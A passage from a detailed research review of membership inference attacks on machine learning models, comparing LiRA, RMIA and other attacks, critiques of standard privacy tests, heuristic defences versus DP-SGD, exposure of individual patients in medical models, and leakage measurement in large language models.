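The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. LiRA flagged about 2,435 members in the second study and RMIA about 1,250, so their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.51 even if LiRA had found every member that RMIA did. The attacks agree more when their lists are about equally long. When Pollock and colleagues ranked the members by each attack's score, RMIA's top 2,500 included about 1,925 of the roughly 2,600 members that at least one of the three attacks had flagged. LiRA had missed fewer than 200 of those 2,600, so the Jaccard index between its list and RMIA's top 2,500 must be above 0.5.

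The strength of the attacks is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues justify using 20 reference models by citing Carlini and colleagues, who found that a version of LiRA with a shared variance works well with 16. But Pollock and colleagues identified twice as many members with 256 models as with 16. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA only matches RMIA with 16 reference models but outperforms it with more.

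A lack of suitable reference models may have weakened LiRA further. Wang and colleagues say they used its online version, which compares models trained with and without the target record. But they trained their reference models on data that contained none of the target records, so it is unclear how they obtained models trained with the target. Their LiRA caught about 75 members at 0.1% FPR, while flagging records at random would have caught 15. Two attacks this close to chance will often flag different records, whether or not they detect different kinds of leakage.

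Both studies could still be right about the attacks they tested. LiRA, RMIA and Attack R all compare the target model's confidence with that of reference models, so a strong LiRA attack may well find most of the members the other two find. Pollock and colleagues did not test the loss trajectory attack, which uses a different signal and was the best single attack on two of the three image datasets in the other study. Nobody has shown that LiRA with 256 reference models also finds the members that the loss trajectory attack finds.

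Whether attacks expose different records matters for evaluating new methods as well as for choosing an attack for an audit. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), for example, develops a method for finding exposed records that needs less computation and checks it against LiRA's results. If LiRA misses a distinct group of members, a method that reproduces its results perfectly will miss them too.

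Researchers could decide the matter by training many target models on random halves of one dataset, so that every record is a member for some models and a non-member for others. They would attack each model with LiRA, RMIA, Attack R, difficulty calibration and loss trajectory, and repeat every attack with new random seeds. They would run LiRA with 20, 64 and then 256 reference models, about half of them trained on any given target record. They would make every comparison at the same final FPR, once at 10% and once at 0.1%.

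The main result would be the share of members that each rival attack finds and LiRA misses. The researchers would compare this with the share that a second run of LiRA finds and the first misses. They need this baseline because LiRA's results vary between runs. Jebreel and Sánchez found an overlap of only about 0.5 between the members LiRA flagged in two training runs, even with 256 reference models. If a rival adds no more members than a second LiRA run does, there is no reason to think it detects anything different.

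Having many target models would also let the researchers check the FPR for each record. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an FPR calculated over pooled records need not hold for each one. An attack with a pooled FPR of 0.1% may flag a few unusual records far more often than that when they were not in the training set. If only the loss trajectory attack flags a certain member, the researchers should therefore check how often it flags that record on models trained without it.

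If adding reference models reduces the number of members LiRA misses to about the variation between its own reruns, then the disagreement came mostly from weak attacks, and an auditor with enough computation could rely on LiRA alone. But if the loss trajectory attack keeps finding members that LiRA misses, and rarely flags those records when they are absent from the training data, then even an auditor with 256 reference models needs more than one attack.

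## The case that standard tests overstate leakage

Researchers who want stronger, better-matched or combined attacks worry that an audit will miss leakage. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, who re-examined LiRA, worry instead that an audit will overstate it. They argue that the usual tests of LiRA favour the attacker in three ways: the target model is more overfitted than one a company would deploy, the tester sets the threshold using the target's true membership labels, and half of the candidate records are members.

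The attack itself was not weakened. LiRA used its full 256 reference models, which had the same architecture as the target and training data from the same source, and it queried 18 versions of each image.

### Better-trained target models

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained image classifiers in three ways. The first, the standard way, follows the original LiRA experiments. The second adds common measures against overfitting: more varied distortions of the training images, a stronger penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The third applies similar measures while fine-tuning a model pretrained on ImageNet. They also ran tests on a dataset of shopping records, without pretraining. The table shows LiRA's results with thresholds set from the true labels.

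| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on new data | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| | Against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| | Against overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| | Against overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| | Against overfitting, pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
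| Traffic signs | Standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| | Against overfitting, pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | Standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| | Against overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the measures against overfitting cut the share of members the attack identified to about a quarter, and pretraining cut it to a twentieth. Accuracy rose in both cases, whereas the noise in differential privacy usually lowers it. The traffic-sign model leaked little even with standard training. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues find it paradoxical that the models most vulnerable to the attack are the least fit for use where privacy matters.

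The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on new data divided by the average loss on the training data. Across 41 training configurations, its rank correlation with LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.78. A developer can compute it in minutes, without any reference models. The loss ratio can also differ greatly between models with similar generalisation gaps. On CIFAR-10, the measures against overfitting reduced the gap from 6.3 to 4.7 percentage points and the loss ratio from 71 to 1.9. The model with standard training classified most new images correctly, but it was far more confident about the images it had trained on.

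The ratio is still only a rough guide. CIFAR-100 had a much lower ratio than CIFAR-10 under standard training, yet LiRA identified more of its members. Among the models in the table with a ratio below 2, the TPR ranges from 0.1% to 4.5%. In one model, an extreme weight penalty brought the ratio down to 1.0 by ruining the model, which classified only 19% of new images correctly. The ratio is most useful for comparing training methods on the same dataset. Like the generalisation gap, it can be low even when a few people are badly exposed.

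### False alarms when members are rare

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, and someone runs it on 100,000 people.

| Share of members | FPR | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50 | 495 | 9% |

The attack is the same in the first two rows. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a member by TPR/FPR, which is 50 here. Even odds become 50 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 50 to 99. If the FPR rises to 0.5%, a flag multiplies the odds by only 10.

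In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues examined 61 published pairings of an attack with a dataset. Only 16 passed their test, which requires 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member. Of the 37 pairings with enough information to check the target model, seven had a model with a generalisation gap of at most 10 percentage points and an accuracy within 5% of the best known. Their conditions also included a limit on computation that rules out training two or more extra models, and no attack met all the conditions at once.

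Near-certainty is a demanding standard, though. An insurer or employer might act on a 34% chance that someone has cancer, especially if the chance was 1% before. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues themselves accept that moderate precision can give an attacker leads to investigate. An attacker who already knows that a neighbour was a patient at the hospital that trained the model also starts with better odds than one choosing from the general population.

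The review also makes an argument that does not depend on how well any attack performs: an attacker can be sure of a person's sensitive attribute only if the training data cover the whole population, and then everyone's membership is already known. This is persuasive when the attribute varies among the members. It is much weaker for a model trained only on cancer patients, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis. An attacker who has the person's own scan does not need the data to include every other patient.

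### Thresholds set without the target's labels

An outside attacker cannot check a threshold against the true labels, so Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues took each of their 256 models in turn as the target. They found the threshold that gave the intended FPR on each of the other 255 models and used the median of those thresholds. The next table separates the effects of the three changes on CIFAR-10 at an intended FPR of 0.1%. The precision figures in the second and third rows are calculated from the reported TPRs.

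| Change from the standard test | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 99% |
| Training against overfitting | 2.7% | 96% |
| Training against overfitting, pretrained | 0.5% | 84% |
| Thresholds from other models | 10.2% | 99% |
| 1% of candidates are members | 10.3% | 51% |
| All three changes, no pretraining | 2.8% | 22% |
| All three changes, pretrained | 0.6% | 5% |

Better training causes the largest drop in the number of members caught, and the rarity of members causes the largest drop in precision. Losing the true labels makes little difference for the standard models at this FPR.

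Variation in thresholds matters more at an intended FPR of 0.001%, the level that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues emphasise. For CIFAR-10 models trained to limit overfitting, a typical threshold differed from the median by 27%, compared with 7.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. When 1% of candidates were members, precision averaged 67% for these models and 49% for the pretrained ones. Precision was 100% when thresholds were set using the true membership labels.

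Small counts explain part of that drop. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false alarms per model. A threshold set with the labels must therefore produce no false alarms, which makes its precision 100% by construction. Without the labels, LiRA caught around 50 members per model, and one false alarm was enough to cut precision from 100% to about a third.

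The models trained to reduce overfitting had an average FPR of 0.033%, about 33 times the intended level, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. A single model with an FPR of about 7.5% would produce both figures if the other 255 stayed close to the intended level. Thresholds seem to transfer well to most models but fail badly on a rare one, and an outside attacker can't tell which kind of model they face.

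An attacker can also try to control precision directly by capping the share of non-members among the records it flags. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a procedure for this that can be added to an existing attack. It estimates how likely each record is to be a non-member, adjusts the estimates across the whole batch, and compares them with a chosen limit. The procedure learns from outside data with known membership, so a poor match between that data and the target could presumably make it less reliable too.

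### Flagged records and rankings

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. They counted an image as vulnerable in a repeat if LiRA flagged it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At an FPR of 0.001%, two repeats shared about half of their vulnerable images, but of the 4,833 images that were vulnerable in at least one repeat, only 367 were vulnerable in all 12. Wang and colleagues saw similar disagreement when they reran other attacks.

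Low agreement across 12 repeats is less serious than it sounds, because each extra repeat can only shrink the set of images detected in every repeat and enlarge the set detected in any. Requiring only one detection in 128 models is also a lenient criterion. At an FPR of 0.1%, 15% of the images were detected in all 12 repeats under that criterion, compared with 40% when an image had to be detected in at least ten of the models.

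Ranking images gave more consistent results across repeats than using thresholds did. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues ranked images by how much LiRA's typical score rose when a model had trained on them. The rank correlation between repeats averaged 0.83. Two repeats shared 330 of their top 500 images, and an image in the top 1% in one repeat but not in another was usually still in the other's top 6%. The combined list from the rankings had to include 2,280 images to capture about 370 that were vulnerable in every repeat, but it was less than half as long as the list required with thresholds.

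An auditor who wants to know which records need protection should therefore take many of the top-ranked records, not just the few flagged at a strict threshold. The variation between retrained models does not show that a given model is safe, because each may memorise somewhat different records and a company deploys only one.

### Pooled scores

The remaining criticisms concern how auditors calculate LiRA's results. Jälkö and colleagues prove that when an auditor pools many records' scores and sets a single threshold, the pooled FPR is the average of the records' individual FPRs.

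Suppose training on a record raises its log-odds by two standard deviations for 16% of records and by half a standard deviation for the rest. A single threshold of 3 on LiRA's log-ratio then gives a pooled false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Exposed records (16%) | Other records (84%) | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, one threshold for all | 0.62% | almost 0% | 0.1% |
| TPR, one threshold for all | 31% | almost 0% | 4.9% |
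| FPR, adjusted scores | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TPR, adjusted scores | 14% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

With one threshold for all records, nearly all the correct guesses and nearly all the false alarms come from the exposed records. An exposed person who was not in the training data faces six times the stated risk of being wrongly identified as a member.

To correct this, Jälkö and colleagues subtract each record's average score under the OUT models (those not trained on it) and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. If the scores are Gaussian, non-members then follow the same distribution for every record, so one threshold gives every record the same FPR. Offline LiRA already works this way. The adjusted test may no longer be the best possible one for a record whose scores vary by different amounts depending on whether the model was trained on it.

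To check the correction, Jälkö and colleagues trained 4,096 models, measured each record's TPR directly at an FPR of 1%, and averaged the results. Ordinary pooling overestimated this average in every setting. The adjusted scores gave estimates close to it with as few as 64 models.

The pooled figure correctly measures the success of an attacker who searches a long list for any members they can find. In the example, that attacker would identify 4.9% of the members at a pooled FPR of 0.1%. An auditor would be mistaken to read the figure as the risk to an average person at that FPR.

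### Reference models that share a pool of data

Auditors also save data by drawing every reference model's training set from one fixed pool, typically using half of the pool each time. Any two training sets then share many records, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. LiRA divides by the variation between reference models, and when that variation is too small, members and non-members look further apart than they are.

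For a training set of N records from a pool of N₊, sampling theory gives

observed variance ≈ true variance × (1 − N/N₊).

When each model uses half the pool, the variance halves and the measured separation grows by a factor of √2, or 1.41. If a record's true AUC is 0.76, the measured AUC is 0.84. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the effect on census records and tissue images by comparing models trained on subsets of the pool with models trained on fresh samples of a larger population. The overestimate grew as the training sets took up more of the pool.

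The simple correction divides the variance by 1 − N/N₊ and spreads out the target models' scores to match. It requires no more training, but it can overcorrect, because part of the variation comes from random starting weights and other sources unrelated to the pool. Suppose the data contribute a variance of 1 and everything else contributes 0.5, for a true total of 1.5. The variance observed with half the pool is 1.0, which the simple correction raises to 2.0. The fuller correction repeats the test with a different fraction of the pool. With a tenth of it, the observed variance is 1.4, and the two observations are enough to calculate both contributions. On the census data, the simple correction tended to give too low an AUC when the models used a large share of the pool, and the fuller one usually came closer.

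Whether the smaller variance is an error depends on the attacker. The uncorrected test measures exactly the variation faced by someone who knows that a developer picked 25,000 records from a particular list of 50,000. Differential privacy protects a record even from an attacker who knows all the others. The correction is appropriate when estimating what an outsider with only similar data would achieve.

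### What could leak and what an attacker would learn

An auditor can accept these measurements and still dispute that they make leakage unimportant. The auditor has the true labels, wants to know what the worst-case attacker could learn, and has no reason to assume that future attackers will be poorly informed. Even at the reduced TPR of 2.7% on CIFAR-10, LiRA correctly identified about 680 of 25,000 members with only 25 false positives.

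These figures are also averages, and Moritz Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning." Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 4% on average but reached 99.9% for the most vulnerable records.

The medical models of Knolle and colleagues are hard to dismiss as unrealistic. Their diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results, although they trained on about half the data. In the dermatology test, the model that exposed one patient in ten was pretrained on more than 14 million images. Diagnosis in that test improved as models grew, and exposure rose with performance, contrary to the paradox that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues describe. Some patients in an emergency-department dataset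 remained vulnerable when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

The shared-pool bias probably inflates these results too, since each model trained on about half of the patients. But the highest AUCs remain high after correction. If all the variation came from the choice of data, a reported AUC of 0.95 would fall to 0.88, and one of 0.99 to 0.95.

The dispute is easier to settle once the auditor separates how much a model could leak from how much a realistic attacker would learn.

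| Criticism of standard tests | How much could leak? | How much would a realistic attacker learn? |
|---|---|---|
| The target models are overfitted | Valid, if the deployed model is better trained | Valid, for the same reason |
| The tester uses the true labels | Not valid, because the auditor wants the highest figure the attack can reach | Valid, mainly at extremely low FPRs |
| Half the candidates are members | Not valid for TPR and FPR, which do not depend on the share | Valid, unless the attacker has other grounds for suspicion |
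| Flagged records change with retraining | Valid for choosing which records to protect | Largely beside the point, because the attacker faces one fixed model |
| Pooling hides differences in FPR | Valid for claims about individuals | Valid for an attacker with one person in mind, but not for one searching a list |
| Reference models share a pool | Not valid if the attacker might know the pool | Valid if the attacker has only similar data |

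Only the criticism of overfitted targets applies equally to both questions, and an auditor can meet it by testing the model that the company will deploy. Even then, a lower score may partly reflect an attack that works poorly on well-trained models. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also ran LiRA with one shared variance for all records. On the standard CIFAR-10 models, this version caught 9.1% of members, compared with 10.3% for the usual version. It caught 3.5% compared with 2.7% on the models trained to reduce overfitting, and 0.8% compared with 0.5% on the pretrained models. Some of the apparent fall in leakage therefore occurred because the usual version became less able to detect it. They tried no other attack that adjusts for the difficulty of each record, so nobody knows how much more one might have found.

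## What a weak or failed attack shows about leakage

When LiRA identifies fewer members of a better-trained model's training set, either the model leaks less or the attack works less well on it, and an auditor cannot tell which from the score alone. An attack that consistently beats guessing does prove leakage, provided that members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them, because the attack must then be using information that the model leaks. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack detected no leakage on the records tested, by the measure used.

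A failed attack is evidence against leakage if the attack would probably have succeeded against a leaky model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model leaks seriously, and the attack gives a false alarm on 5% of models that do not. A failure lowers that chance to about 10% if the attack detects serious leakage 90% of the time, but only to 46% if it detects it 20% of the time. Auditors rarely know this detection rate, and in several areas of research they have overestimated it.

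### Defences that passed the usual tests

Differential privacy tends to lower accuracy, so researchers have proposed many heuristic defences, which aim to stop known attacks but come with no proof. The evidence for such a defence is usually that an attack on it failed. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five of them on CIFAR-10:

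- HAMP trains the model to be less confident. When a user queries the model, HAMP also replaces the confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from settling below a chosen floor.
- SELENA trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate them, but for each record it uses only the teachers that did not train on it.
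- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images, which a generator produces with the help of a model trained on the real ones.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on images without labels and then adds a simple classifier. The study covered two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

For each defence, they trained 64 models and tested 500 images, with each image in the training data of half the models. They attacked every model in turn, using the other 63 as reference models. The standard test used LiRA on ordinary images. For the stronger test, they replaced these images with canaries meant to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real images, and adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. The last two columns of the table give the TPR at 0.1% FPR.

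| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Standard test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
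| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

Data-free distillation scored best of the five heuristic defences in the standard test and nearly worst in the stronger one. The standard test therefore ranked the defences incorrectly, and it also greatly underestimated leakage for the most exposed records.

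Two of the defences needed a different attack. LiRA relies on confidence scores, which HAMP scrambles. The adapted attack ignores these scores and instead records which of 18 shifted and mirrored copies of an image the model classifies correctly. A model tends to get more of the copies right if it trained on the image. On ordinary images, this attack identified almost three times as many members as LiRA did.

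LiRA is weak against self-supervised learning for another reason. It uses the loss of the final classifier, but most of the training happens earlier, when the network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. The adapted attack measures that similarity. With direct access to the inner part of a SimCLR network, it identified about three times as many ordinary members as LiRA did. With access only to the final outputs, the improvement was small, from 5.8% to 7.1%. The figures for the stronger test on self-supervised learning assume direct access, which many outside attackers would not have.

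For RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation, Aerni and colleagues used ordinary LiRA in both tests, so the whole increase came from attacking different records. Against RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, the canaries were images with random wrong labels, which a model has to memorise.

Wrong labels do not work against every defence. The self-supervised models learned only 1.3% of the wrong labels they trained on, so images from an unrelated dataset made better canaries. Against SELENA, wrong labels worked better when the mislabelled photo had a near-duplicate in the training data. SELENA's teachers provably leak nothing about a record when queried on that record alone, but the proof does not cover queries on similar records. Some teachers that never saw the duplicate will have trained on the mislabelled photo, and they pass its wrong label to the final model. Wrong labels alone raised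 the TPR from 6.8% to 13.8%, and near-duplicates raised it to 52.7%. The duplicate was in the training data only half the time, so the TPR could hardly have been higher.

Few real records look like these canaries, so the higher figures estimate the risk to the most exposed members, not to a typical one. Aerni and colleagues have some evidence that these estimates are realistic. In models without a defence, the most vulnerable real images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land, and LiRA did about as well on the canaries as on the single most vulnerable image. CIFAR-10 also contains some mislabelled or ambiguous images with near-duplicates, which SELENA's inventors had thought unlikely. But the comparison with real images used only undefended models, so the match may be looser for the five defences.

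DP-SGD did much better in the stronger test, even though Aerni and colleagues tuned it for accuracy and gave up any useful privacy guarantee. The medium-accuracy version had an ε above 3,000 and the high-accuracy version an ε above 100 million. Heuristic defences of similar accuracy leaked at least five times as much. This advantage disappeared when they increased accuracy by another 0.8 percentage points, which raised the TPR from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA had a lower TPR than that and was also more accurate.

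DP-SGD's good scores also come from failed attacks. With ε this large, no proof supports them, and they depend on LiRA and the chosen canaries being strong enough. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model, but the heuristic defences also looked safe until someone designed better tests. Still, Aerni and colleagues' tests detected every canary in the undefended models, which makes DP-SGD's scores much better evidence of privacy than the other defences' original scores.

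*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) adopts this way of testing and the same model designs, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models, to compare attacks on undefended training, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD. *DIME* (2026) extends the evidence on DP-SGD to diffusion models, which generate images. Its new attack beats the strongest earlier one by 8 to 15 percentage points of AUC on models trained without a defence. But on a model trained with DP-SGD on 1,000 photos of faces, at an ε of 1, 4 or 10, all five attacks tested did little better than guessing.

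This failure is more informative than most, because the attacks worked on a model trained in the same way without the noise. At an ε of 1, the privacy guarantee also limits any attack to a balanced accuracy of about 73%. At an ε of 10, it would allow an almost perfect attack, so the only evidence of protection there is that these five attacks failed. The paper overstates this result by calling DP-SGD a complete defence, since an average over 1,000 photos could hide a few that remain exposed.

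### Exposed people behind a low average

Suppose an attacker can always tell that a model trained on ten of its members, but can learn nothing about anyone else. The auditor tests all the members against an equal number of comparable non-members. The table shows how the scores change as the developer adds more safe members to the training data.

| Members | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR for the ten exposed members |
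|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.505 | 1.1% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5005 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.50005 | 0.11% | 100% |

With 100,000 members, the scores are so close to the 0.5 and 0.1% expected from guessing that chance could explain the difference, but the ten people are no safer than before. Aerni and colleagues give an extreme example, a "name and shame" program that outputs 1 if a particular person is in the training data and 0 if not. On a large enough dataset, the program appears almost perfectly private under the standard test.

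Real models show the same pattern less starkly. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used 64 as reference models and attacked the rest, which gave them nearly 10,000 trials with each image as a member and as many with it as a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 4% overall and 99.9% for the most exposed image, the figures that Jälkö and colleagues cite. The TPR for the 500 most exposed images together was 63%, so even an average over the riskiest records understates the risk to the most exposed one, because risk falls steeply within the top 1%.

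Knolle and colleagues found the same gap in medical models, where some patients had an individual AUC close to 1 although the pooled scores looked safe. The study, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covered seven datasets, including 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World. Earlier studies of medical models had measured only average risk and found attacks no better than chance.

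A search through 377,110 patients will turn up some high AUCs by luck, but not one close to 1. Each patient's AUC compares about 100 models trained on the patient's record with about 100 trained without it. If the record had no effect, the AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04, and even the highest of 377,110 such AUCs would usually stay below 0.7. An AUC of 0.95 or more is therefore strong evidence that the patient is exposed.

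The risk also differs between groups. Knolle told Physics World that patients from minority groups with few records in the training data tend to be over-represented in the top 1% of risk. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, reports the same for groups defined by disease or by how the data were collected. This is probably because a model cannot learn much about an unusual patient from other people's records, so training on that patient changes its predictions more. An average dominated by common kinds of patient will be most misleading about the people at greatest risk.

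Larger models also exposed more patients, so a hospital that replaces its model with a larger one can't rely on the old audit, even if the training data stay the same.

For most patients, though, the low averages were roughly accurate. The Technical University of Munich's press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) says the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data. The earlier studies were wrong only if they concluded from a low average that every patient was safe.

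### Near-chance results on language models

Training reference models for a large language model takes so much computation that most early attacks did not use them. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Four used only the target model, scoring a passage by its loss, its loss divided by its compressed size, its loss compared with that of slightly altered copies, or the loss on its least predictable words. The fifth took the passage's loss under the target model and subtracted its loss under a single existing model built by another developer.

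The members came from the training part of the Pile, a public text collection, and the non-members from its test part. Except on computer code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6. On Wikipedia text, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.52 against the largest model, and the attack with a reference model had 0.58.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that these models were trained on a huge amount of text about once, so a single passage may leave little trace. Attacks did better on models that had gone through their training data several times, which supports this explanation. The other is that ordinary non-member text often overlaps with the training data, which makes members and non-members harder to distinguish. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in non-member scientific papers also appeared in the training data, and for computer code the figure was 77%. When the researchers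 kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of the loss attack on papers rose from 0.53 to 0.79. This made the test easier but didn't improve the attack, because the remaining non-members were unusual texts that a model would predict less well in any case.

Exact membership is also a narrow definition of leakage. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in some members with others of similar meaning. With its threshold set to flag 10% of real non-members, the reference attack flagged only 4% of the altered papers and 8% of the altered Wikipedia passages. It therefore flagged these near-copies less often than texts the model had never seen. A paraphrase can reveal a sensitive fact, such as a product's launch date, as well as the original text does, so an attack can fail on the paraphrase even if the model has learned the date.

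### Successes that did not prove leakage

Some researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7 on large language models. Duan and colleagues obtained similarly high AUCs by changing the non-members. Their members were Wikipedia articles from before March 2020. When they used articles created from August 2023 onwards as non-members, the AUC of the reference attack rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The attack could now succeed by separating old topics from new ones.

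Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found similar flaws in eight published test sets. They wrote "blind" attacks, which try to separate members from non-members without querying any model. On a sound test set, a blind attack can do no better than chance. On all eight sets, their blind attacks beat the best published result from an attack that used the model. The table shows results for four of the sets.

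| Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events, before 2017 and after 2022 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books, collected in different ways | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier dates and March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, February and March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

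The blind attacks were very simple. One flagged a paper as a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022, and this caught 10.6% of members with no false alarms. Even papers written a month apart differed in wording. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

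Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations reveal nothing about leakage. They are right about the test sets, but the attacks may still have detected some real leakage along with the differences in date and topic. Many of the blind attacks were trained on labelled examples from the same test set, which gave them an advantage over attacks that had no such examples. The test cannot separate leakage from the differences in date and topic, so a high score is not proof of leakage.

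An auditor who cannot get matched non-members can at least measure how much the mismatch affects the result. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a control in which the auditor repeats the whole test on a model that trained on none of the records. Any success there must come from differences between the two sets of records, so only the extra success on the real target counts as leakage.

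### Strong attacks on language models

Duan and colleagues could not tell whether their attacks were too weak or the models leaked little. Hayes and colleagues addressed this by training more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models and chose members and non-members at random from the same web text.

| Parameters | Training | AUC |
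|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass, amount of text matched to model size | 0.70 |
| 302 million | One pass, amount of text matched to model size | 0.69 |
| 1 billion | One pass, amount of text matched to model size | 0.55 |
| 44 million | Whole dataset, one pass | 0.62 |
| 44 million | Half the dataset, two passes | 0.74 |
| 140 million | 7 million documents, ten passes | 0.80 |
| 140 million | 524,000 documents, one pass | 0.60 |
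| 140 million | 524,000 documents, three passes | 0.94 |
| 140 million | 524,000 documents, 13 or more passes | Almost 1 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the models do leak. Under typical training, with one pass over a large dataset, its best AUC was just below 0.7. The results for repeated training show that LiRA can work very well on language models that have memorised their data. More reference models would not have raised the AUC much, since going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Both findings suggest that the scores after one pass are low mostly because the training data leaves weak traces in the model.

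Besides adding reference models, researchers can strengthen an attack by giving it a better signal. When Hayes and colleagues gave LiRA the model's average raw scores for the tokens instead of the loss, the AUC on a 140-million-parameter model dropped from 0.68 to 0.58. Researchers who had tried only the raw scores would have underestimated the leakage, however many reference models they trained. A better signal that is still unknown could raise the AUC above 0.68.

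Even LiRA's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents it scored highest, 713 were members, compared with half of the documents in the whole pool. On image models, nearly all of its most confident guesses are right. Across 64 target models, LiRA classified a given member correctly 54% of the time on average, and its estimated chance of doing so varied considerably from one model to the next.

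Finding a member did not mean the model would reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the 713 members. They found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction, so an auditor worried about a model repeating its training text has to test for that separately.

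### Measuring the trace directly

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up study, measured how much training on a document changes a language model and how much of that change the attacks detect. It used OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters whose developer publishes the training data and their exact order. The researchers made 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then reran a late stage of the model's training, which covers 50 billion tokens. The developer's own model went through the same stage without the inserted documents, so it is a nearly exact control.

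The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once and had not seen either document before. Training on a document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. The next table shows how well different attacks recovered it.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
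| Loss, no reference model | 0.52 | At most 1.6% |
| Loss relative to a model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 3.7% |
| Loss relative to the developer's matching model | 0.77 | 3.8% |
| The same, divided by an estimate of the document's noise | 0.78 | 8.8% |

The near-chance result without a reference model was therefore a failure of the attack. The attack mainly measured how predictable a document is, which no longer helped distinguish members from non-members once the pairs were matched. Using the public version of the model from just before this stage as the reference raised the AUC only slightly, to 0.60.

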